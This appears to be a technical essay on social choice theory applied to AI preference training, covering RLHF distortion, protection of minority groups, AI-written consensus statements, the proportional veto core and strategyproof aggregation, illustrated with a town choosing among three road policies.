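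Their analysis allows for people sometimes choosing the policy they like less. Each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry formula based on their own utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a number β sets how reliably they choose what they prefer. If the town's values are divided by 10 and β = 1, a northerner picks A over B 57 per cent of the time, and a southerner picks B over A 65 per cent of the time. B then wins 51 per cent of all comparisons with A, so RLHF ranks B first. With β = 10, northerners choose their preferred policy 95 per cent of the time and southerners almost 100 per cent. A wins again, because when people nearly always choose the policy they prefer, their choices reveal little about how strongly they prefer it.

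If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. The limit is 1.08 for β = 1 and about 5 for β = 10. To prove it, Gölz and colleagues construct a population with a small minority. For β = 10, let 4.8 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every comparison comes out even, so the data cannot identify the special answer. Yet its average value is 0.048, five times that of any other. A developer who guesses wrong takes something precious from the minority and gives the majority almost nothing.

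RLHF can do worse than this limit. Its distortion grows at least linearly and at most quadratically in β without the penalty for moving away from the original model, and can grow exponentially with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion in this analysis.

The exponential failure harms the majority. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, most users like answer c best and slightly prefer a to b, while a tiny minority likes only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, and the minority's votes make b do slightly better against c than a does. But the original model almost never gives answer c, and the penalty keeps c rare. That leaves a and b, and RLHF selects b, although most users prefer a.

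Nash learning from human feedback does not use reward scores. It looks for a policy, possibly a random mixture of answers, that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons. The name refers to the equilibrium of a game between policies, not to Nash welfare. If majority preferences form a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method spreads probability over the answers in the circle. Gölz and colleagues proved that the method's distortion equals the theoretical limit, with or without the penalty.

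That guarantee is for the average user, and any particular group can still do badly under it. When the town's residents choose reliably, A beats both rivals, so Nash learning always follows A and the southerners get 0. Nash learning's advantage over RLHF may also be smaller than it first appeared. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens if the compared answers come from the original model. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, cite a 2026 analysis of this case by Oko and colleagues. In that analysis, if developers also cap extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β, as Nash learning's does.

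### Protecting the worst-off group

A designer who wants to protect the southerners needs a different objective. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how well a single reward can represent diverse preferences and proposes learning several rewards instead. Its algorithm alternates between estimating which reward model fits which data and refitting the models. It then trains one policy to maximise the reward of the group that scores lowest. The method was tested on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, both small by current standards.

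With the town's true values, the best policy under this objective follows B eight times out of nine and C otherwise, which gives everyone an average of about 6.4 points. Compared with B alone, each southerner gains 0.4 and each northerner loses 0.6, so total welfare falls from 660 to 644. Compared with A, which standard RLHF favours, each northerner loses 3.6 points and each southerner gains 6.4.

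However, comparisons do not supply these true values, because they reveal only the gaps between a group's rewards and not the overall level. Adding 5 to all the southerners' rewards would leave the predicted choices unchanged but make the southerners look better off. The developer must therefore choose a zero point for each group, and this choice can determine which group gets the protection. As with maximizing the welfare of the worst-off generally, protecting a very small group can also leave everyone else much worse off.

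Group robust preference optimisation, which Ramesh and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses known group labels. As Brodkey and colleagues explain, it measures how poorly the policy fits each group's choices and gives more weight to the group with the largest error. This helps a neglected group but may worsen the fit for groups that the policy already fits well. A large error can also mean that a group's own members disagree. If they split evenly on every pair of responses, the usual measure of error cannot fall below 0.69. Training would keep focusing on that group even though its error could fall no further, while another group stayed at 0.65, even if a different policy could bring that second group down to 0.2.

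Badly chosen group labels can remove the protection entirely. Suppose the developer groups the town's residents by age, and 60 per cent of each age group are northerners. Both age groups then have the same average values as the whole town, so helping the worse-off age group means maximising total welfare. If northerners valued A at 12 instead of 10, the chosen policy would be A, and the method would not protect the southern minority.

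An algorithm can try to infer unlabeled groups from people's choices, but it needs more than one choice from each person. An even split on a single question may mean that nobody cares or that two camps care intensely. Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to show how preferences vary across the population. A designer could then maximize Nash welfare or protect the worst-off. This would put some burden on annotators, because they would answer more questions and the developer would have to link each person's answers.

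Developers can also detect disagreement without finding out who disagrees. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer. They combined comparisons judged for helpfulness with comparisons judged for harmlessness, and tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of these prompts. Ranking answers by the bottom of their range reduced this to 13 per cent in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions. If it came from two communities instead, ranking answers this way could suppress an answer that one group needs because the other strongly dislikes it.

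### One model or several

All these methods produce a single policy for everyone. A chatbot with user accounts could instead give northerners A and southerners C. The table compares this with the shared policies, assuming that residents care only about the answers they receive themselves.

| What the assistant does | Each northerner | Each southerner | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 10 | 0 | 600 |
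| B for everyone | 7 | 6 | 660 |
| B eight times in nine, otherwise C | 6.4 | 6.4 | 644 |
| A 60 per cent of the time, C 40 per cent | 6.8 | 4 | 568 |
| A for northerners, C for southerners | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

A method that Halpern and colleagues describe for developers without labels could produce the random mixture of A and C. It learns a set of reward functions that split over each pair in the same proportions as the annotators, and the system can then draw one at random. Each group gets its way in proportion to its size, but both groups would do better under B.

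Brodkey and colleagues developed a method for serving labelled groups that may overlap. With ten groups, training a separate model for every combination could require about a thousand models. Their algorithm instead keeps one mixture of answers per group and gives each person a blend of their groups' mixtures. It guarantees every group at once the same distortion limit that Nash learning achieves for the population, with distortion measured against the best single policy for that group. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer, distortion can approach 1, which means almost no loss.

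This guarantee requires more data for small groups because its precision depends on the number of comparisons from their own members. A group that makes up 1 per cent of users needs about a hundred times as much total data as the whole population does for the same precision. Labels that reveal nothing about preferences do not improve on the limit for a single policy.

To test the method, Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person and formed six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so the worst-served group would have been better off with no preference data than with Nash learning, which raised average welfare but lowered it for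 several groups. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, which may have made the gain from serving groups separately look larger than it would be for other groups.

Coffee is also an easy case, because people seldom mind what others drink. The town's residents may mind strongly if the same assistant gives their neighbours the opposite answer about a disputed road. If this lowered each resident's welfare by more than 3.4 points, average welfare would be higher with B for everyone. Separate service also requires the system to identify each person's group, and a southerner misidentified as a northerner gets 0 points instead of the 6 they would get from B.

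Some decisions cannot vary by user, such as whether a road is open or closed. Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, which has led to calls to limit it. Groups that have heard different accounts of the road may be more optimistic about their own case when they have to negotiate, and in Fearon's model such optimism can rule out a deal.

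### What the theory leaves open

By 2026, researchers widely treated preference training as a form of social choice. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe the training objective as an implicit aggregation rule and list 18 open problems. They warn that properties such as proportionality can emerge from training but break easily, for example when the data change. Much of the work on distortion estimates only the average loss, but *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines which participants or groups cause it.

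Most of the theorems concern one prompt with a fixed list of answers, but Halpern and colleagues stress that a model in use has to generalise to new answers, new prompts and people who never served as annotators. Even if a reward model satisfies an axiom, the policy trained on it may violate that axiom.

The distortion bounds depend on β, a given parameter assumed to be the same for everyone. Real groups may differ in how carefully they answer, perhaps because some annotators work in a second language or under more time pressure. If southerners answered less carefully than northerners, their choices would be closer to random, and the training method would treat their strong preferences as weak ones.

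## Guarantees for minorities when the group decision is a written text

So far, the town's residents have chosen between three prewritten policies. Suppose they instead want a joint statement about the disputed road, which the assistant will give to anyone who asks. Every possible text is now an option. A vocabulary of a million words allows 10^120 sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list on a ballot or for a voter to rank.

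*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways classical voting fails when a group must choose a text. First, voters can only elect an option that somebody has listed. The 2016 Brexit referendum offered staying in the European Union or a clean break, so no compromise could win, however many people might have supported it. Second, a voting rule needs to know how people rate each option, and nobody has rated a text that doesn't exist yet. A language model can help with both by writing new options and predicting how a person would rate them from what that person has already said. Nobody can prove that a language model will answer correctly, so Fish and colleagues first prove what a procedure guarantees if the model answers perfectly, and then measure how close a real model comes.

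### A slate with a statement for every large group

The procedure produces a slate, a short list of statements that together represent a population's views. It sends two kinds of query to a language model. A discriminative query asks how a given person would rate a given statement. A generative query asks for the statement whose r-th highest rating within a group is as high as possible. With r = 20, the statement has to appeal strongly to 20 members of the group, and the others' ratings don't matter.

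To choose five statements for 100 people, the procedure works as follows:

1. Ask for the statement with the best 20th-highest rating among the people who remain.
2. Match that statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Repeat until there are five statements.

The resulting slate satisfies balanced justified representation. For n people and k statements, this means that the people can be matched to the statements, n/k to each up to rounding, so that no group has a justified complaint. A group of at least n/k people has a justified complaint if, for some level θ, they would all rate the same statement at θ or higher but all rate their own matched statements below θ.

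To prove this, suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at 5 or higher, and consider the round in which the procedure first sets one of them aside. All 20 were still present when that round began, so the procedure could have chosen their statement, whose 20th-highest rating was at least 5. The statement it did choose must have a 20th-highest rating at least as high. Everyone matched to it in that round therefore rates the statement at 5 or higher, including the first of the 20 to leave.

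If A, B and C were the only possible statements in the town and residents rated them by their values, the slate would contain A three times and C twice. Every resident would be matched to a statement worth 10 to them. The older axiom of justified representation does not require equal-sized matches. It would therefore also accept a slate with one copy of A and four of C, since everyone likes something on it.

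Matching each person to a single statement also discourages vagueness. Suppose a slate holds two statements. Two people each have a specific statement worth 3 to them and nothing to the other, and two vague statements are each worth 2 to both people. Rules that add up a person's ratings across the slate favour the vague pair, which gives each person 4 rather than 3. Balanced justified representation requires the specific pair, because it matches each person to a statement worth 3 rather than 2.

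A language model can read only a limited number of people's answers at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if each generative query covers at most an eighth of the population, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially in the worst case. In that case, the popular statements are hidden among a great many others that appeal only to a few of the people in the query. If opinions have some structure, such as varying along a few dimensions, random samples of people are enough, and the samples don't have to grow with the population.

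### A test with people

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the procedure on abortion policy. They asked 100 US residents to describe their views and to rate how well each of five example statements captured their opinion, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers withheld some ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which predicted them with an average error of 0.93 points. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was worse at finding people who could agree on a statement, so a clustering algorithm grouped them and the model only wrote the text.

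Three of the five statements on the slate supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with it but favoured keeping it legal in cases of hardship. A new sample of 100 residents then rated the statements. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement, and 84 of the 100 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one person rated theirs below "well". These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the best possible matching.

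A much simpler method did almost as well. When GPT-4o read all the answers and wrote five statements from a single prompt, 78 people gave their matched statement one of the top two ratings, and the average rating was 5.15, compared with 5.31 for the full procedure. The researchers also checked each slate for groups whose members would all have been better served by a statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five members against the full procedure's slate and nine against the simpler one, and a justified complaint requires 20. Both slates therefore passed the test, although it covered only ten statements. The full procedure's main advantage is thus its guarantee for harder populations than this one, where a single prompt might overlook a group.

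### When the predictions are wrong

The guarantee assumes that the model answers perfectly. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up paper, proves how much of it still holds for a modified procedure when the model makes errors. If each predicted rating can be wrong by up to β points, the guarantee rules out only outcomes in which a group's members all rate their assigned statements more than 2β points below a level that another statement would reach for all of them. With β = 1 on the abortion scale, a group could be left with statements that capture their views "very well" when another would do so "exceptionally". No procedure can promise more with predictions this inaccurate. The average error of 0.93 doesn't show what β was in the abortion study, because β is the largest error, which can be much higher.

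Errors in writing statements instead raise the size a group needs. If the model finds statements with only 40 per cent of the best possible support, a group must be two and a half times as large to have a guaranteed claim. With a slate of five, a group would need 50 of the town's 100 residents, so the 40 southerners would lose their protection. In simulations, the procedures did much better than these worst cases.

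Boehmer and colleagues also built PROSE, a program that divides a word limit between groups, so that a tenth of the population gets about a tenth of the words. On drug reviews and on residents' proposals for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, it scored higher than four simpler methods. But GPT-4o produced the scores, not the people who had written the texts. The scores correlated only weakly with the predictions PROSE had obtained from GPT-4o for the same people, so two prompts to the same model gave considerably different estimates of what these people would approve of.

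For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues propose that participants vote on each other's statements as well as on the slate, and adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements gives a large enough group a justified complaint. This would catch prediction errors that made the system miss a statement somebody had written, but not errors that made it miss a statement nobody had thought of.

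### A single statement, and the objection to Schulze voting

A slate can contain contradictory statements. An AI mediator such as the Habermas Machine instead looks for one text that the whole group can share, and it uses the Schulze voting rule to choose among the drafts. Schulze compares the drafts in pairs and elects any draft that beats every other by a majority, so in the town it would elect A.

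In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that a rule for finding common ground should not let a slight majority override everyone else. The Habermas Machine's developers found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but this was an average across their experiments and does not guarantee protection for any particular group.

The developers chose the Schulze method partly because adding copies of a draft does not change the result. Chooi and colleagues argue that this can be harmful. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral drafts that voters consider interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If 51 per cent of voters prefer the insulting draft, it wins under Schulze, because the 99 neutral drafts count as one. They would instead let a small group block the insulting draft because it is rare among the model's drafts.

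### The proportional veto core

Their alternative comes from Hervé Moulin, who proposed in 1981 that a group's power to veto options should be proportional to its size. With m options, a group that makes up a share s of the voters may veto v of them, where v is the largest whole number below m × s. The group vetoes an option if there are m − v other options that every member prefers to it. The proportional veto core consists of the options that no group vetoes.

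In the town, m = 3. Multiplying m by each group's share gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 for the northerners and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 for the southerners, so each group may veto one option. All northerners prefer A and B to C, so they veto C. All southerners prefer B and C to A, so they veto A. Neither group can veto B, because it would need to prefer two options to B and prefers only one. A coalition with members from both groups can't veto B either, since no option is better than B for both. B is therefore the only option in the core.

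The protection can disappear abruptly when there are few options. With 34 southerners and 66 northerners, B still wins. With 33 and 67, the southerners' proportional share of the three options is 0.99, so they cannot veto any of them, while the northerners' share is 2.01, so they can veto both B and C.

The requirement that all members prefer the same options is also essential. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) examines a stricter version in which each member only has to prefer enough options to the one being vetoed, even if the members prefer different ones. If one voter ranks the options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, the two together then veto even the compromise b, because each prefers another option to it. This leaves no options. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) notes that the core is never empty under Moulin's definition. Every option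 in it is also Pareto optimal.

### Finding an acceptable statement by sampling

Counting options doesn't work when there are infinitely many, so Chooi and colleagues weight each statement by the probability that a language model would write it. A group that makes up a share s of the people can block a statement if there is a set of statements, with total probability above 1 − s + ε, that all its members prefer. With ε = 0, a group of 30 per cent can block a statement if its members all prefer the same alternatives, and these make up more than 70 per cent of what the model would write. A larger margin of error ε makes blocking harder. Some margin is necessary because, with infinitely many statements and ε = 0, every statement may be blocked.

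To find one, the model first writes many statements. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a person at random and deletes the remaining statement that person likes least, until only one statement is left.

To see why this protects groups, suppose everyone in a group prefers every statement in some set to the survivor. Each time one of them had a turn, the survivor was still available, and they deleted a statement they liked even less. So none of the group's deletions came from the preferred set. Since that set excludes both the survivor and every statement the group deleted, it is too small to let the group veto the survivor.

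This argument covers only the statements and people that the algorithm happened to draw. With just A, B and C in the town, B survives only if one of the two turns goes to a northerner and the other to a southerner, which happens 48 per cent of the time. With 300 statements, 100 for each policy, B survives about 99 per cent of the time.

Chooi and colleagues prove that the number of statements and turns needed depends on the margin ε and the permitted chance of failure, but not on population size. This number grows roughly with 1/ε², and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. For a margin of 10 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of failure, 30 draws are enough to produce an acceptable statement, but identifying one takes about 10,800 by the formula in their proof. Comparing these two at a time would take people about 58 million comparisons. To meet the formal guarantee,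 a model would therefore have to predict most of the judgements, and prediction errors would again be a problem.

### Who decides what the options are

Unlike the Schulze method, the veto core is sensitive to copies, so the choice of statements to include affects each group's power. Suppose somebody adds A*, a slightly worse copy of A, to the town's three options. The northerners may now veto two of the four options, and they veto B and C because they prefer both A and A* to them. The southerners may veto only one option, and they veto A*. A wins, although nobody's opinion of the original policies has changed.

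Chooi and colleagues accept that the participants must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable. They suggest, among other things, having the model write each statement from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen participant. This can also defeat the southerners, although it sounds neutral. If residents all ask for their favourite, 60 per cent of the statements will propose A and 40 per cent C. The northerners can then block B, because they prefer more than 40 per cent of the statements to it. The southerners can't block A, because they would need to prefer more than 60 per cent of the statements to it. If some statements propose B and the rest are still split 60 to 40 between A and C, B wins only when it makes up more than a third of the total.

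*Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a family of rules, k-ApprovalVeto, that lets a designer choose between these results. Each rule weights an option by the number of voters who rank it among their top k. With k = 1, only first choices count and A wins in the town. With k = 2, the weights are 60 for A, 100 for B and 40 for C, and B wins. Raising k gives minorities more protection and the majority less power.

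### Experiments with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules on six political topics. For each trial, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini simulated 100 invented people with detailed biographies, wrote one statement for each person and ranked all 100 statements from each person's viewpoint. The voting rules received only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers calculated the smallest margin ε at which no group among all 100 voters would block the winner. A lower ε is better, and zero means that no group has a valid veto. One of the rules, veto by consumption, always picks a statement from the proportional veto core of its sample.

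| Rule | Abortion, average margin | Abortion, 99th percentile | Healthcare, average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.08% | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| Borda | 0.75% | 14.3% | 0.05% |
| Schulze | 1.08% | 14.3% | 0.30% |
| Random statement | 6.09% | 31.0% | 0.82% |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 8.65% | 33.4% | 1.58% |

These results partly support the objection to Schulze. Schulze's average margin was small on every topic, so a typical winner was close to acceptable, but in the worst abortion trials it picked a statement that a group could block even with a large margin. The rules came out in the same order on real data, including rankings from participants in the Habermas Machine's trials.

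The simulation was also an easy case, because the prompt asked every invented person to write a "bridging" statement that sought common ground. Few of the options can therefore have resembled the town's A and C. If people had stated their demands instead, even the veto core might have protected minorities less. The rankings also depended on how the task was worded. When the researchers asked the model to score all 100 statements at once, in two of three settings it ranked them in almost exactly the reverse of the order in which they appeared. Asking it to pick the ten best and ten worst in successive rounds solved this.

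The researchers also had a GPT model write a common statement. For a politically mixed population, its statements on abortion were usually harder to block than the Schulze winner, but this was not true for most of the other topics. The model did much worse with conservative voters. Given only the topic of abortion, it wrote statements with an average margin of 28 per cent for conservatives and 2 per cent for progressives. Adding descriptions of the voters reduced the conservative figure to 11 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for veto by consumption. A mediator that relies on a model to judge what a reasonable compromise is may therefore be much less acceptable to one side than to the other.

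### Statements that nobody vetoes

A statement can avoid a veto even if nobody likes it much. The core excludes a bland text only if a large enough group agrees on an alternative it prefers. Suppose the town had 50 northerners and 50 southerners, and a vague fourth statement, E, were worth 4 to each northerner and 7 to each southerner. No group would veto B or E, even though total welfare would be 650 under B and only 550 under E.

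Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that many statements may pass the test, and they suggest choosing the one with the highest Borda score. Here, however, B and E tie with 150 points each, because each group ranks one of them second and the other third. To choose between them, a mediator would need ratings with the common unit or fixed zero point that welfare comparisons require.

### A slate or a single statement

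A slate is more useful if the southerners and northerners have not yet agreed on what they disagree about. Three copies of A and two of C show how many people hold each view, and nobody has to endorse a text they dislike. But the slate leaves out B, the only option the groups could settle on, because B is nobody's favourite. The assistant also can't give one joint answer that says both A and C. For a decision that binds everyone, the veto core works better, provided the available statements include enough compromises.

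It isn't known which format reduces hostility more. Fish and colleagues asked people how well a statement captured their own opinion, but not whether they could accept the other side's, and Chooi and colleagues used simulated voters. A town could use both formats, starting with a slate to establish what each group wants and then drafting compromises that residents can veto.

The choice between a slate and a single statement matters most for small groups. In a population of 100, a slate of five guarantees nothing to a group of 15, because a claim requires 20 people. If the group is choosing a single statement, the same 15 can block a text if they all prefer more than 85 per cent of the alternatives to it. They could therefore block a text that insults them if few alternatives do, but probably not one that ignores them if most alternatives ignore them too.

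## Groups that misreport their preferences, and rules that remove the incentive

A group that understands how a rule works may get a better result by misreporting its preferences. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain this way, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that few voting rules are strategyproof. Their theorem covers rules that turn rankings into a single winner without using chance, accept every possible ranking and allow at least three options to win. Any such rule either has a dictator, a voter whose first choice always wins, or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting.

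### Two blocs and a Borda count

If the town's residents rank the policies honestly, A wins the Borda count with 120 points to B's 100 and C's 80. No single resident can change the winner by misreporting, but 21 southerners together could make B win by falsely ranking it above C.

1. The southerners report B, C, A. B rises to 140 points and wins.
2. The northerners respond with A, C, B. B drops to 80, and A wins with 120.
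3. The northerners' ballots now help C, so the southerners go back to their honest ranking. C wins with 140.
4. The northerners also go back to their honest ranking, and A wins again.

| | Southerners report C, B, A (honest) | Southerners report B, C, A |
|---|---|---|
| Northerners report A, B, C (honest) | A wins | B wins |
| Northerners report A, C, B | C wins | A wins |

In every cell, one of the groups would do better by changing its report, and allowing other rankings doesn't change this. The group that votes last has the advantage, because the northerners can always get A if they know the southern ballot, and the southerners can always prevent it if they know the northern one.

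If the blocs vote at the same time, each has to choose at random whether to misreport. Neither gains by changing its odds when the northerners misreport three times in eight and the southerners eight times in eleven. A and B then each win about 45 per cent of the time, and C, which has the lowest total welfare, wins the other 10 per cent. Northerners average 7.8 points and southerners 3.75. A lottery that chose B two-thirds of the time and A the rest would raise those averages to 8 and 4. The vote therefore produces conflict in the sense used by *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, because the lottery would be better for both groups.

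A vote on first choices would avoid this contest, but only because the northern bloc would be a dictator.

### Medians, lotteries and payments

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* adapts a 1990 result that describes what all strategyproof rules share. Each participant in effect faces a menu of results that depends only on what the others report, and the rule gives them their favourite from that menu. Borda does not always give participants their favourite. When the northerners are honest, the southern bloc can obtain either A or B, but its honest ballot gives it A though it prefers B.

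The simplest way to avoid the theorem is to allow only two options, because a majority vote between two is strategyproof. Groups may then compete over which two options are put to the vote. For example, the town chooses A if the vote is between A and B, but B if it is between B and C.

A median rule allows more options if they lie along a single scale and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Each resident names a favourite point, and the assistant adopts the middle one. A resident whose favourite lies north of the median cannot pull the median closer by naming a point further north, and naming a point south of the median can only push the median away. Averaging would reward exaggeration, because a more extreme report always moves the average.

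The drawback is that the median ignores how strongly people feel. With 60 of the 100 residents at A, the median is A. A designer can protect the southerners by adding fixed ballots that belong to nobody, an idea from Moulin's 1980 work on these rules. With 21 fixed ballots at B, the middle of the 121 ballots is B, and A would need 61 supporters to win. The rule remains strategyproof because no resident can change the fixed ballots, but whoever places the fixed ballots decides how much protection the minority gets.

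Random dictatorship picks one resident at random and adopts that person's favourite. A ballot matters only if the resident who cast it is picked, so nobody has a reason to misreport. In the town, the rule chooses A 60 per cent of the time and C otherwise, which is worse for both groups than B.

Payments can support the compromise. One standard scheme asks for everyone's values, chooses the policy with the highest total and charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others. If each group counts as one participant and points can be converted into money, the southerners pay 180, or 4.5 each, because without them the town would choose A, worth 600 to the northerners, instead of B, worth 420. By the same calculation, the northerners pay 160, or about 2.7 each. The northerners could make A win by claiming to value it at 12, but they would each pay 4 points more for a policy worth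 only 3 more to them.

The payments total 340 of the 660 points that B creates. If the town refunded each group's payment, it would restore the incentive to exaggerate. The scheme also measures preferences by willingness to pay, which favours richer groups.

Researchers have trained neural networks to set outcomes and payments, mainly for auctions. An and Du explain that this training often penalises regret, the most a participant could gain by misreporting. Under Borda, the southern bloc's regret is 6 points per person when everyone is honest. To measure regret, the training program must search for the most profitable misreport, and a weak search can miss it. A mechanism that seems strategyproof in training may therefore still be manipulated by participants who search harder.

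### One dishonest annotator

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies RLHF methods that estimate a separate reward for each annotator and then combine the estimates. Annotators cannot directly submit the weights they give to an answer's features, but they can misreport those weights by choosing between answers as someone with different weights would.

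In one example, two annotators judge answers with two features. The first annotator cares only about the first feature, and the second annotator cares only about the second. Answer a scores 0.5 on both features, while answer b scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. A method that maximises total welfare chooses a if both annotators are honest, because a has a total of 1 and b has 0.75. But the first annotator can pretend to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first. Answer a then appears worthless to them, and the method chooses b. The dishonest annotator gains 0.25 and the other loses 0.5.

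A similar trick works against MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues' method for protecting the worst-off group. An annotator who pretends to get nothing from an answer becomes the one the method protects.

The damage can be much larger. Suppose 100 annotators each get almost 1 point from answer a, one annotator gets a tiny benefit from answer b, and the method accepts claims of up to 100 points from anyone. The single annotator can claim nearly 100 points for b by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody. The method then chooses b, and total welfare falls from almost 100 to almost zero. This worst case, adapted from a proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues, depends on one person being able to claim as much as everyone else's real benefits combined. Lowering the cap on claims would reduce the damage, but it would also understate any real preference above the cap.

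Requiring strict honesty also limits the welfare a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method for k annotators can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. Suppose each of 100 annotators values a different favourite answer at 1, a shared second choice at 0.99, and everyone else's favourites at almost nothing. The shared answer produces a total of 99, but letting one annotator dictate the answer produces only about 1, even if that annotator is drawn at random.

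To get around this limit, the researchers assume that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from their choices, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

If the estimates were exact, the system would increase every feature with a positive median weight and decrease every feature with a negative one. Exaggerating a weight would change nothing, and reversing its sign could only hurt the annotator. With a limited number of comparisons, some incentive to misreport remains, but the upper bound on that incentive halves when each annotator supplies four times as many comparisons.

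The method needs a lot of data. Part of the bound on lost welfare grows with the number of annotators and shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons from each. To keep that part constant with ten times as many annotators, each would have to supply about a hundred times as many comparisons. The researchers still prefer this method to paying annotators for honesty, which they think is often impractical. They did not test the method in experiments.

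The proof that welfare approaches the optimum also requires the median weight to approach the average as more annotators join. This is plausible if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not if there are two unequal camps. If 60 per cent of people mildly want a feature and 40 per cent strongly oppose it, the median reflects the majority's mild preference however many people take part, so the method would neglect the minority even though it removes the incentive to misreport.

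### Impact space and voting on each query

*Algorithmic Impact* leaves aside how to estimate preferences and asks which rules are strategyproof once people report them. It treats a model's work as a long series of queries, each with two possible responses. A model's impact is the average, over all queries, of

(chance of giving the first response − 1/2) × (features of the first response − features of the second).

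Suppose half the town's queries offer a choice between a detailed response and a brief one, which differ by 2 units of detail. The other half offer a choice between a cautious response and a bold one, which differ by 2 units of caution. If the model always gives the detailed response and gives the cautious one 75 per cent of the time, its impact is 0.5 for detail and 0.25 for caution. A resident who values a unit of detail at 4 and a unit of caution at −2 gets, on average, 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 points more per query than from a model that picks responses at random.

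Impact space is the set of all impacts that a model can achieve or come arbitrarily close to. In this example it is a square from −0.5 to 0.5 in both directions. Everyone's welfare is a weighted sum of the impact's coordinates, so finding the policy with the highest total welfare is a standard linear optimisation problem. The paper proves that a designer can pick any impact inside the space and work back to a single model that produces it.

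One family of strategyproof rules settles each query by a separate vote. Residents indicate which response they prefer but not how strongly. The rule can be a majority vote, a lottery or something in between, as long as extra votes never make a response less likely and a response that everyone prefers is always chosen. A resident's welfare is the sum of what they get from each query. An honest vote can only help their preferred response on that query, and lying about one query cannot help them on another. This is consistent with the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which applies to rules that accept every possible ranking of overall outcomes, because the assumption that welfare adds up across queries excludes many of those rankings.

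Random dictatorship belongs to this family. The designer can usually train one model that gives everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery, instead of running a separate model for each resident. For instance, if 60 per cent of residents prefer the detailed response, the model gives it 60 per cent of the time.

Ordinary RLHF is also strategyproof in this framework if annotators always choose the response they prefer. If they choose less consistently, the model learns from how often each person picks a response, and annotators can gain by exaggerating. Someone with a mild preference, who would honestly choose a response 73 per cent of the time, does better by choosing it every time. The strategyproofness result also assumes that training and use involve the same mix of queries, and that the model gives each response as often as the fitted rewards predict. If the developer optimises more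 strongly, the model may give only the highest-scoring answer, and the southerners' trick of ranking B above C can work again.

The paper uses four sets of human choices to estimate how much welfare random dictatorship would lose. The choices concern which patient should receive a kidney, where a charity should send donated food, which language model response is better, and whom a vehicle should spare in a trolley problem. The table gives the loss as a share of the best achievable welfare, with welfare measured as the gain over choosing at random. The last column shows how well the fitted preferences predicted choices that were not used to fit them.

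| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average size of the majority | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 80% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 76% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 71% | 60.1% |

Random dictatorship loses more welfare where people disagree more. The paper calls the losses limited, which is fair compared with the worst case, where almost all the welfare can be lost because a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. But a loss of 42 per cent is still large. The trolley figure is also the least certain, because a coin toss would predict half the choices correctly and the fitted preferences did only slightly better. The food data come from just 19 people. None of these participants had a reason to misreport, so the figures show how much welfare the rule would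 lose but not how much manipulation it would prevent.

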